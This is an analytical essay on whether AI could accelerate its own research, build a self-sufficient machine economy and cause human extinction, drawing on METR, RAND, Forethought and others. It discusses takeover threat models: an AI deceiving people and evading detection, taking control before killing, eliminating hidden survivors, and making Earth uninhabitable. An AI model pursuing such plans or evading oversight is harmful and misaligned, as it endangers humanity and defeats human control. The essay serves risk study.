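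*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The paper fitted two versions of its model. Researchers and computing power can replace each other in the baseline version, but not in the version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. The disagreement isn't surprising with a sample of four companies over ten years, but it means we don't know even whether the most important number in the debate is above or below the threshold.

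Two of the nine economists summarised their paper for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. They write that an acceleration could fade because of too little data, too few chips to train or run models, or slow experiments. AI might also become very good at research without becoming better at anything else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The relationship they are least sure of is how much a more capable AI speeds up progress in algorithms, which is roughly what r stands for here.

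### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed figures from inside a company. By May 2026, its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that an eightfold increase in code implies a researcher's total output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as compact as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

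Research is harder to measure than code. Anthropic tests it by giving each new model a program that trains a small AI and asking for a faster version. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a more open-ended test, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the solution didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

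Both tests have a score that a computer can check, and AI does best on tasks of that kind. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain in AI's ability to choose goals. It adds that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so AI could speed up research a great deal without being good at choosing problems. That is plausible for a while. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest and clears the low branches. Large early gains on the easier research problems don't establish that AI can solve the harder ones.

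In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after eleven weeks with the company's data and staff. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but warned that this figure is very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

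In informal polls, Anthropic's own staff put their personal speedup from the best internal model much higher, at around twelvefold, though METR treated this as very weak evidence. Enthusiasm probably explains some of the gap between twelve and two, but a bottleneck would also produce such a gap. In the formula above, twelve times as much thinking with the same chips gives a pace of 1.85. The formula's numbers are only illustrative, so the close match to two is luck, but a bottleneck would still make the pace rise by less than the amount of thinking.

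A pace near double also makes the early chapters of *AI 2027* look more accurate. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would have raised the overall pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The scenario's progress multiplier excludes computing power, which accounts for about half of overall progress, so that pace would correspond to a multiplier of about 2.4. The scenario's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. METR's error bars make this comparison rough.

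Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because, Infobae reports, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the details could give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR worries that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

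In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may instead have come from large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced such training. Nobody credited AI systems doing research, because the AI of 2024 wasn't good enough. Anthropic's models made one similar jump, in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It found acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and traced it to reasoning models. METR's attribution deserves more weight, because METR had interviews and internal records that nostalgebraist didn't. But the timing fits both accounts, and Anthropic withheld the records that might decide between them.

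#### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

A second line of evidence comes from OpenAI. Most of a language model's raw ability comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that its models' loss on the company's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics one after another.

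In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take OpenAI six months.

The "seven times" figure is high partly because progress in the earlier years was slow. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) writes that the jump looks like two years of ordinary human research arriving at once, together with chips that OpenAI had so far failed to use for bigger training runs. OpenAI more or less agrees, attributing most of the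 acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing and a smaller part to automation, though it has seen "meaningful design contributions" from AI in the most recent models.

OpenAI worries that if AI can suddenly resolve old questions in mathematics, it might do the same for pretraining. It thinks many fundamental advances in quick succession are conceivable as soon as 2027. OpenAI concedes that the analogy is weakened by deep learning's greater reliance on experiments, since a mathematical proof can be checked without a cluster of chips. Still, it notes that the field has a history of overlooking simple ideas for years, and an AI that found several of those would not need many experiments to confirm them.

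Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years, but that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his figure that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. Compute remains a bottleneck because, although better methods can reduce the compute needed for the final training run, finding those methods takes thousands of trial runs.

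Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. In Kaplan's comparison, as IT之家 reports it, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Capabilities can therefore improve rapidly while loss stays flat.

All this is good evidence that AI was speeding up AI research by late 2026, but poor evidence about r. A one-off doubling of the pace could come from a higher k or from the first stage of a runaway. Telling them apart would take several further doublings, after adjusting for the growth in chips. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the assessment and has little confidence in that finding.

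### Machines that copy themselves

Building more chip factories is one way to overcome a chip shortage. Anthropic lists the pace of chip production and electricity-grid expansion among the things that could stall AI progress, and both depend, for now, on human labour. The scenarios' first claim therefore leads to their second, that machines could run an industrial economy by themselves.

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself without each generation being simpler than the last. The difficulty was that a machine that builds another apparently has to contain both the plan of its product and the means to build it. His solution has four parts. A constructor builds whatever a set of instructions describes. A copier duplicates the instructions without interpreting them. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the new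 instructions into the new machine. The instructions themselves are the fourth part, and they describe the other three. They don't have to include a description of themselves, because the machine uses them first to build and then as text to copy. Cells turned out to use DNA in much the same way.

That shows that self-copying is logically possible, but von Neumann's machine floated in a store of ready-made parts. Real industry has to make the parts, and the machines that make them, from raw materials.

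Engineers use the word *closure* for the share of its own parts that such a system can make. In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a factory for the Moon that would begin as a seed of about 100 tonnes and make a copy of itself in about a year. Robert Freitas, who took part, and William Zachary estimated in 1981 that such a factory might make 90 to 96% of its own mass. The rest would be light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which would come from Earth. Even 96% closure is far short of what the factory would need to keep growing without those supplies.

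Suppose a machine economy makes 99.99% of its own weight and imports only chips, at 100 grams per tonne of machinery. If human-run plants can supply 10,000 tonnes of chips a year, about the scale of the world's present output of silicon wafers, those chips are enough for 100 million tonnes of new machines a year. An economy of a million tonnes could double several times before reaching this limit. After that, it could add at most 100 million tonnes a year unless its suppliers expanded, so its growth would no longer be exponential. However small the imported share, long-run growth depends on how fast the suppliers expand. Cutting the share tenfold raises the limit tenfold, but a growing economy would reach the new limit after three or four more doublings.

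Survival without people is a different test, and in one way a harder one. An economy that only has to keep running can be small and can stop growing, but it needs a supply of every part it uses, including those it replaces only once in thirty years. An AI that killed its chip suppliers but had a ten-year stockpile of spare parts would have ten years to learn to do without those suppliers.

#### The hard parts

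Chip manufacturing is the usual example of a step that would be hard to do without people. The most advanced chips require machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of these machines, and each contains around 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. Those suppliers have suppliers of their own, for lenses, lasers, valves and very pure chemicals. Much of the necessary skill has never been written down, so an AI would have to hire the people who have it, watch them work, or rediscover it by trial and error. A machine economy could instead use older, larger chips, which are far easier to make but use more power for the same work. This option is missing from the scenarios, although it would make self-sufficiency much easier.

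Mining is simpler in principle but involves enormous quantities of material. Copper ore is typically less than 1% copper, so producing a tonne of metal requires digging, crushing and processing more than a hundred tonnes of ore. Some mines already use remotely operated and self-driving trucks. Irregular jobs, such as clearing a jammed crusher or replacing a conveyor belt, are harder to automate.

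An expanding economy has to spend energy making solar panels, wires and transformers before the new panels produce any. Fossil fuels would supply that energy for a time, but this would require more mining and drilling.

A machine economy can grow only if it builds machines faster than they wear out. If machines last ten years on average, a tenth of the stock wears out every year. An economy that makes its own weight in new machines each year then grows by 90%. One that needs twelve years to make its own weight shrinks, even with perfect closure and no enemies. Forster's Machine and Kelleam's rusting robots both failed because repair did not keep up with wear.

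Living things show that neither physics nor von Neumann's logic rules out full closure. A bacterium makes all its own parts from simple chemicals and can double in less than an hour, and duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in a couple of days. But both are made largely of water and carbon compounds, at ordinary temperatures, by machinery that took billions of years to evolve. They are evidence that some self-copying technology could be fast, but not that steelworks could be.

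#### Robots in 2026

Humanoid robots are getting cheaper. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500, according to AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. AI Frontiers calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock, replacing human labour at $30 an hour. At that wage, $30,000 buys 1,000 hours of labour, and six weeks contain 1,008 hours.

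The calculation mainly assumes that the robot can do the whole job. The robot's price covers motors, batteries and sensors, but not the ability to find out why a pump is leaking. The calculation also values the robot's work at human wages, which would fall as robots multiplied. Even if a robot earned back its price in six weeks, the number of robots would not necessarily double in that time. The earnings can buy a second robot only if a factory has spare capacity to make it, and they don't make smelters produce metal faster.

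Today's robot industry is much smaller than those in the scenarios, and nobody has yet built a factory that copies itself. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and some 4.7 million in use, most of them arms bolted to a factory floor. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* produce a million robots a month, about 22 times the 2024 rate. Countries that converted their industry for war have achieved increases of roughly that size for particular weapons, with great effort.

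### How fast a robot economy could double

Once machines can do every job in the supply chain, growth is no longer limited by how fast people can be born and trained. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the result an industrial explosion. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill, divides it into three phases. First, AI directs human workers and makes them much more productive. Then robots take over the physical work and build more robots. In the last phase, factories assemble products with atomic precision, as Sable's molecular factories do.

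Davidson and MacAskill think the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One possible reason, based on the feedback model, is that software progress needs new ideas, which may get harder to find, while industry can grow by copying existing factories. Twice as many machines can build twice as fast, which puts industry at r = 1 even without new inventions. Learning by experience would push r above 1, and poorer ores or shortages would push it below.

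Forethought's *The industrial explosion* tries to estimate how quickly learning raises efficiency by comparing how many times production had to double in various fields before efficiency doubled. Computer chips needed about a fifth of a doubling, and farming needed between two and ten. From such figures it concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled.

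Suppose the first doubling takes a year. At the slow end, where the growth rate doubles every five doublings, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, the same ratio as in the software model with r at 1.2. The twentieth doubling would then take about four weeks. At the fast end, where each doubling takes half as long as the last, the twentieth would take about a minute. No factory made of steel can double that fast, so the rule must fail well before then. The historical figures are a weak guide to a twentieth doubling because they come from industries that grew over decades within a much larger economy, without having to remake that whole economy at each step.

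A reader of *The industrial explosion* objects that the energy needed to make solar panels limits how short the doubling time can be. A common rough estimate is that a panel today takes a year to collect the energy used to make it. Even if all its output went into making more panels, and those immediately did the same, the total would take about eight months to double. If half the energy went into robots, mines and factories, doubling would take about sixteen months. Weekly doubling would need panels that collected that energy in days, or a different source of power. Thinner panels or nuclear power would allow faster doubling, so the objection applies more to an economy built on present solar technology than to a superintelligence with time to invent alternatives.

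Some processes are also inherently slow. Making a batch of advanced chips takes about three months and hundreds of steps. In that time, an economy that doubled every week would grow about 8,000-fold. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling times, along with the limits that natural resources would impose. Growth that fast would require machines to make chips in a different way from people today, so the case depends on manufacturing methods that don't yet exist. Doubling times of one or a few years don't require new methods, but they do require closure and robots that can do all the jobs.

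#### Twenty doublings

In 2020 Emily Elhacham and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel estimated that all human-made objects in use weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of all living things. Machines would have to grow to about that mass to rival everything humans have built. Most of the existing mass is concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt, and only a few per cent is metal. The total had been doubling about every twenty years.

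Start with a million tonnes of self-copying machines, about the weight of ten large aircraft carriers. To reach 1.1 trillion tonnes they must multiply 1.1 million times. Twenty doublings give a factor of 1,048,576, which is close enough. The time depends entirely on the pace:

| Pace of growth | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|
| Every 20 years, like human-made mass until now | 400 years |
| Every year | 20 years |
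| A year at first, with the growth rate doubling every five doublings | about 7 years |
| A year at first, with the growth rate doubling at every doubling | about 2 years |
| Every week | 20 weeks |

The size of the seed makes little difference. Starting with a thousand tonnes instead of a million adds only ten doublings, whereas an error in the doubling time changes the total time proportionally. Aiming only for the mass of metal that people have in use, about 40 billion tonnes, would take about five fewer doublings.

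The table's weakest assumption is that the last doubling is as easy as the first. The first adds a million tonnes, which an ordinary mining company could supply, but the last adds about 550 billion. People now extract around 100 billion tonnes of all materials a year, including crops and fuel. Machines that doubled yearly would have to dig more than five times as much in their twentieth year, from deposits already depleted by nineteen years of mining, and waste heat would add to the difficulty. For most of those twenty years, though, the machines would look like a modest industry. After ten doublings they would weigh about a billion tonnes, less than a thousandth of what people have built.

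## Whether an AI could kill every human

Machines that can run an economy by themselves no longer need people, but they might still be unable to kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction as a separate claim that needs its own argument. A disaster could end world trade, topple every government and kill billions without ending the species, because people live in many places and some depend very little on modern infrastructure. Extinction would require something that reaches those survivors too.

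### RAND's search for a way to do it

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. To look for a scenario that would refute this, they worked out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, three dangers that people already think of as existential. They counted only the death of every human as extinction and did not consider whether an AI would try to cause it.

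Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and Vermeer's team judged that firing all of them would most likely leave survivors. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, they would raise less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few of them to irradiate all the usable farmland. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites one model in which a war between Russia and the United States kills over five billion people and leaves around three billion alive, and another that predicts much less soot and a milder outcome.

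Starting such a war would be a separate problem. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports RAND's finding that an AI couldn't "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in the command systems. That could change if governments put AI into the chain of decisions, or if an AI broke into it.

The Lancet Commission on Global Health Threats in the 21st Century was more pessimistic in October 2026. According to UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity*, it concluded that a nuclear war followed by famine, or the malicious use of AI, could cause human extinction within 75 years, though with low probability. But the Commission measured threats by the years of healthy life people would lose, and that total would be nearly the same whether a famine left ten thousand people alive or nobody. RAND's narrower analysis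 is therefore better evidence on whether AI could kill everyone.

Vermeer's team took disease more seriously. They thought engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they infected, and that an AI could help spread them worldwide. But some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them too. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but concluded that "we cannot rule out the possibility" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

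The third case went against the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But factories can make gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes, less than the plastic people make in a year, would leave no place on Earth fit for humans. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental.

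Unlike bombs and germs, heat doesn't have to be delivered to each group of survivors. But it is slow and conspicuous. An AI would have to build or take over a large chemical industry and hide this from international monitors for years.

The study is therefore less reassuring than its reputation. In Vermeer's summary, extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause, though not completely out of the question. He and his colleagues also note that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so that no single one would have to reach everyone.

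### The last few per cent

There are about 8.3 billion people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Each extra nine in a disease's death rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the number of survivors by ten.

| Share of all people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |
| 99.99999999% | fewer than one |

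No past catastrophe comes close to those in the lower rows of the table. According to the studies ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews, the 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5% of the world's population, and the epidemics that followed European colonisation killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. He considers total extinction "a very high bar" even for several such threats combined.

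The death rates in the table are shares of everyone alive, including people who never catch the disease. A disease that killed everyone it infected would still leave 8.3 million people alive if one person in a thousand never caught it. Ships' crews, remote islanders and the winter staff of Antarctic stations would be hard to reach even before people started hiding.

Survivors need one another, so humanity's recovery would depend on where they were as well as how many there were. If 830,000 people survived at random, a city of a million would have about a hundred left, who could probably find each other. If 8,300 survived, the same city would have about one. Several thousand people scattered singly over six continents might well be the last generation, while the same number on one island would have a good chance of sustaining a population. In practice, survival wouldn't be random, because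 many of these people would be saved by isolation, which tends to save whole communities.

The RAND report adds that the next natural catastrophe could wipe out even a viable group of survivors. The record of human survival gives some reason to doubt this. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year. For most of that time there were few humans, and they had stone tools. Modern survivors would be worse at living off the land, but they would know about germs and crop rotation. A more serious limit on this evidence is that it covers only natural hazards, whereas an AI trying to cause extinction would search for survivors.

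### Four things an AI would need

RAND's authors list four requirements that apply to all three of their scenarios:

1. The AI has the objective of causing human extinction.
2. It can control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection for long enough.
4. It can survive and operate without human maintainers.

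Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The first requirement doesn't apply to every scenario. It follows from the choice of methods, since all three take a deliberate campaign to kill every human. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a different possibility, in which an AI alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes and humans die because it is indifferent to them. Such an AI might not have to meet the third requirement either, since it could be open about its plans if nobody could stop it.

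The fourth brings back the problem of self-sufficiency. According to RAND's report, if an AI killed enough people today, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down". *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records a sceptic who expects superintelligence to arrive before machines can sustain themselves, so that a collapse of civilisation would destroy the AI and leave some humans alive.

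That is a good argument about an AI that attacks too early, but an AI that understood it would wait, as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*. The AI also wouldn't need to be fully self-sufficient, because its stock of spare parts would only have to outlast humanity.

As of early 2026, AI was well short of being able to kill every human. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios adds that AI would first have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It also notes recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously by themselves, so some of these abilities exist in weaker forms.

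### Xing's objections

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could produce even a working weapon. In a CNN story that Scripps News carried in September 2026, he says that designing a pathogen is very different from making one. He compares the work to building Lego without instructions, where the order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right and one misplaced piece ruins the model. If designs usually worked, he says, drug design would be very easy. His second objection is that chemical weapons are rare even though their blueprints are openly available, which he credits to regulation, policing and control of supply chains.

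Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answers that a superintelligent AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Many scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Nate Soares thinks it might not need a person's help, because it could use an automated laboratory.

Both answers deal with who would do the work, but not with Xing's point that such work usually fails, and failures take time and leave traces. A much more intelligent AI would presumably fail less often. How much less depends on how much biology it can predict without experiments. The same uncertainty applies to AI research, where a shortage of chips limits experiments.

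The legal controls have failed before, though with results far short of extinction. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, wanted to kill everyone except its own members. In the 1990s it evaded the authorities and carried out chemical attacks that killed about twenty people.

Soares mainly replies that the details don't matter, because an AI that had improved itself far enough would devise methods humans can't imagine. He worries about an AI that "does not need to take our nukes" because it can develop something more advanced from almost nothing. Xing calls this handwaving, acceptable in a debate but not as a basis for legislation, which he thinks needs a chain of physical evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that claims like Soares's can't be proved or disproved. Even Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over these dangers, conceded that it is "very difficult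 to convey specific scenarios", the Los Angeles Times reports.

Soares is right that failing to think of a method doesn't prove there isn't one. But people trust a chess program to win because they have watched it win thousands of games, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. His argument can keep the possibility open, but it gives little indication of how hard the task is. Xing's demand is reasonable if it applies to the separate steps. Researchers can test whether an AI deceives its supervisors, or whether robots can keep a power station running, long before anyone knows whether all the steps would work together. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend much the same approach, with separate evidence for each step.

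### An AI already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, responded a month after RAND's study came out with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It asked why a superintelligence should limit itself to three methods that human researchers happened to pick. More importantly, it objected that RAND had the order of events wrong. It argued that conquerors seldom begin by killing everyone, and instead show enough strength to end resistance. Once an AI had gained control this way, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A reply in the comments below the article adds that the AI would not need to hurry, since it would have billions of years.

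The Observatory's example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and led the country to surrender. The example shows that a country can surrender after very few of its people have died. But the Dutch were already losing to a much larger army, and they expected to live if they surrendered. People who knew that the victor meant to kill them all would have far less reason to stop fighting, so to get a surrender this way, an AI would have to hide that intention or not have formed it yet.

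Once they controlled the Netherlands after its surrender, the Germans murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews, relying heavily on Dutch registers and officials. Others survived in hiding until Germany lost the war. An AI that had taken over the whole world would face no outside army and no deadline.

Another reader of the Observatory's article objects that it changes the question, because RAND set out to study methods that could kill everyone, and losing control of the world doesn't make nuclear weapons any deadlier. RAND's estimates of ash, fallout and lethality would indeed be the same after a takeover. But many of the obstacles in the study are things that people do, such as guarding weapons, monitoring factories and closing off their villages. An AI that ran the police, the factories and the food supply could remove those obstacles one at a time. RAND does say that an AI would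 have to keep operating after a collapse and deal with the survivors, which comes close to this case, though it doesn't analyse the Observatory's scenario, in which an AI is already in charge before the killing starts.

The Observatory, for its part, assumes that control would be complete and permanent. No government has ever controlled every person on Earth, and the people outside an AI's control would largely be the same people who are hard to kill. Unlimited time doesn't settle the matter either, because people have children. Suppose that 830,000 people live beyond the AI's reach and would increase by 3% a year if left alone, about as fast as the fastest-growing countries. If the AI finds and kills a share *d* of them each year, then

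survivors after *t* years = 830,000 × (1.03 × (1 − *d*))^*t*

| Share killed each year | Time until fewer than one person is left |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 21 years |
| 10% | about 180 years |
| 5% | about 630 years |
| 2% | never; the population grows |

If the AI kills less than about 3% of the survivors each year, the population grows despite the killing. Above that rate, even a weak campaign kills everyone within a few centuries. The weak assumption is that the share killed stays constant. The last survivors would be the best hidden, which would slow extinction, but very small groups often die out by chance, which would speed it up. Still, a self-sufficient machine economy that could search the whole planet year after year would have a much easier task than one that had to kill everyone in a single month. The Observatory's conclusion holds for that kind of AI, provided it consistently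 seeks human extinction.

### Losing food, land and air

People could also die because machines took the resources people need to survive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* distinguishes killing that helps an AI gain or keep power from deaths that industrial expansion would cause by default. Critch and Tsimerman's starvation scenario, in which solar panels price out crops, mostly involves the second kind of death.

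The losses would take effect at very different speeds. The world's grain stocks would last a few months, so people who lost their harvests would soon go hungry. *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* estimates that the atmosphere's oxygen would last hundreds of thousands of years even if all production stopped. Poisoned air could kill people much sooner than a lack of oxygen would. The same post argues that farmers can keep depleted soil productive indefinitely with fertiliser and irrigation, but this assumes that people still own the land and can get the fertiliser.

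A sudden attack depends on secrecy and has to work everywhere before people can react. The slow route requires no surprise or wish to kill, but people would have to remain unable to stop the machines for years or decades while they could see what was happening to them. John Clark Levin thinks this is unlikely. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, he argues that humans would fight back, so industrial growth could kill them incidentally only if they had lost all power almost instantly. Once they resisted, an AI would have to give way or use force. He therefore expects a takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little in between.

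Levin may overestimate how quickly people would recognise the danger. In the starvation scenario, people protest only once food is running short, and by then the machines outnumber them. His argument is stronger against the idea that billions of people would starve without a war.

The slow route could also leave survivors. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. At that rate, 830,000 people need about 1,600 square kilometres, roughly the area of Greater London, and 5,000 people need about 10 square kilometres. If machines took over 99.99% of the world's farmland and then stopped, the rest could feed a population far above Vermeer's minimum. The last farms would probably be in mountain valleys and on small islands, which are poor sites for factories. Taking land would therefore cause extinction only if the machines took all of it, or if their growth also changed something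 people couldn't escape, such as the temperature or the air.

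## How machine growth could make Earth uninhabitable

A machine economy that kept expanding could kill people as a side effect, by taking their farmland or by changing the temperature and the air. How much expansion that would take depends largely on physics, and is easiest to measure in energy. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) of power, while the Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight.

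Everything people have built weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes and uses an average of only about 18 watts per tonne, because most of it is concrete and gravel. A rack of AI chips draws tens of kilowatts per tonne. The same mass of machines would use 1,100 TW at 1 kilowatt per tonne, or 11,000 TW at 10 kilowatts per tonne, which is close to the point where the climate may stop being stable.

### Land and sunlight

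Averaged over day, night and all latitudes, about 185 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of the Earth's surface. Panels that turn a fifth of this into electricity produce 37 watts per square metre, so generating 20 TW would take about 540,000 square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of France. If that area doubled four times, the panels would still fit in the Sahara. After five doublings they would take up about as much land as all the world's crops. After eight they would cover nearly all the land on Earth, leaving little room for forests, towns or other machines.

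In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, warned that artificial plants with leaves no better than solar cells could outcompete real ones, "crowding the biosphere with an inedible foliage" (quoted in Freitas, 2000, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*). On Freitas's figures, all the photosynthesis on Earth runs on about 140 TW, only seven times what humans use. The living world needs little energy, but it has to collect that energy over an enormous area. Machines could therefore starve most land life by occupying that area, while using only a few per cent of the planet's sunlight.

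If machines covered the land to collect sunlight, they would end farming, forests and most land animals. Life in the sea, where algae do about half of the world's photosynthesis, would survive unless the machines covered the sea as well. Nuclear reactors would need much less land for the same power, but they produce a great deal of heat.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the rate:

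power radiated = σ × area × T⁴

where σ is a constant of nature and T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). To radiate 122,000 TW, the Earth needs a T of about 255 K, or −18 °C. That is the temperature high in the atmosphere, where most of the escaping radiation comes from. The surface is about 33 degrees warmer because greenhouse gases trap heat below that level. If machines add waste heat W, in terawatts, the balance moves to

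T = 255 × (1 + W/122,000)^¼

Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would be 1,220 TW, about six doublings from today's level, and would raise Earth's temperature by 0.6 degrees. The rise is small because the heat a planet radiates increases with the fourth power of its temperature, so slight warming is enough to shed the extra heat.

The formula leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. If the climate responds to waste heat as it does to carbon dioxide, with about 3 degrees of warming for each doubling of the gas, 1% would warm the surface by nearly 2 degrees.

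*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses a similar formula and compares the results with estimates of how much heat living things can tolerate. One study it cites suggests that a rapid rise of about 6 degrees could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. Another finds that a rise of 12 degrees could make large parts of the Earth too hot for placental mammals, including humans. With climate feedbacks of the usual strength, 12 degrees of warming would take about 8,000 TW of waste heat, or 8.6 doublings. This is an extrapolation, because nobody has measured how the climate responds to that much added heat.

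#### The runaway greenhouse

*The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) explains why, past a certain point, a hotter planet stops losing more heat to space. Normally a warmer surface sends out more radiation, which restores the balance. But a hot ocean fills the air with water vapour until the lower atmosphere blocks all the heat radiated from the surface. Radiation then escapes only from high in the atmosphere, where the temperature hardly changes however hot the surface gets, so extra heat evaporates more water without increasing the heat lost to space. The warming stops only when the surface reaches about 1,400 K, hot enough to radiate at wavelengths that water vapour lets through. By then the whole ocean has evaporated and all life has died.

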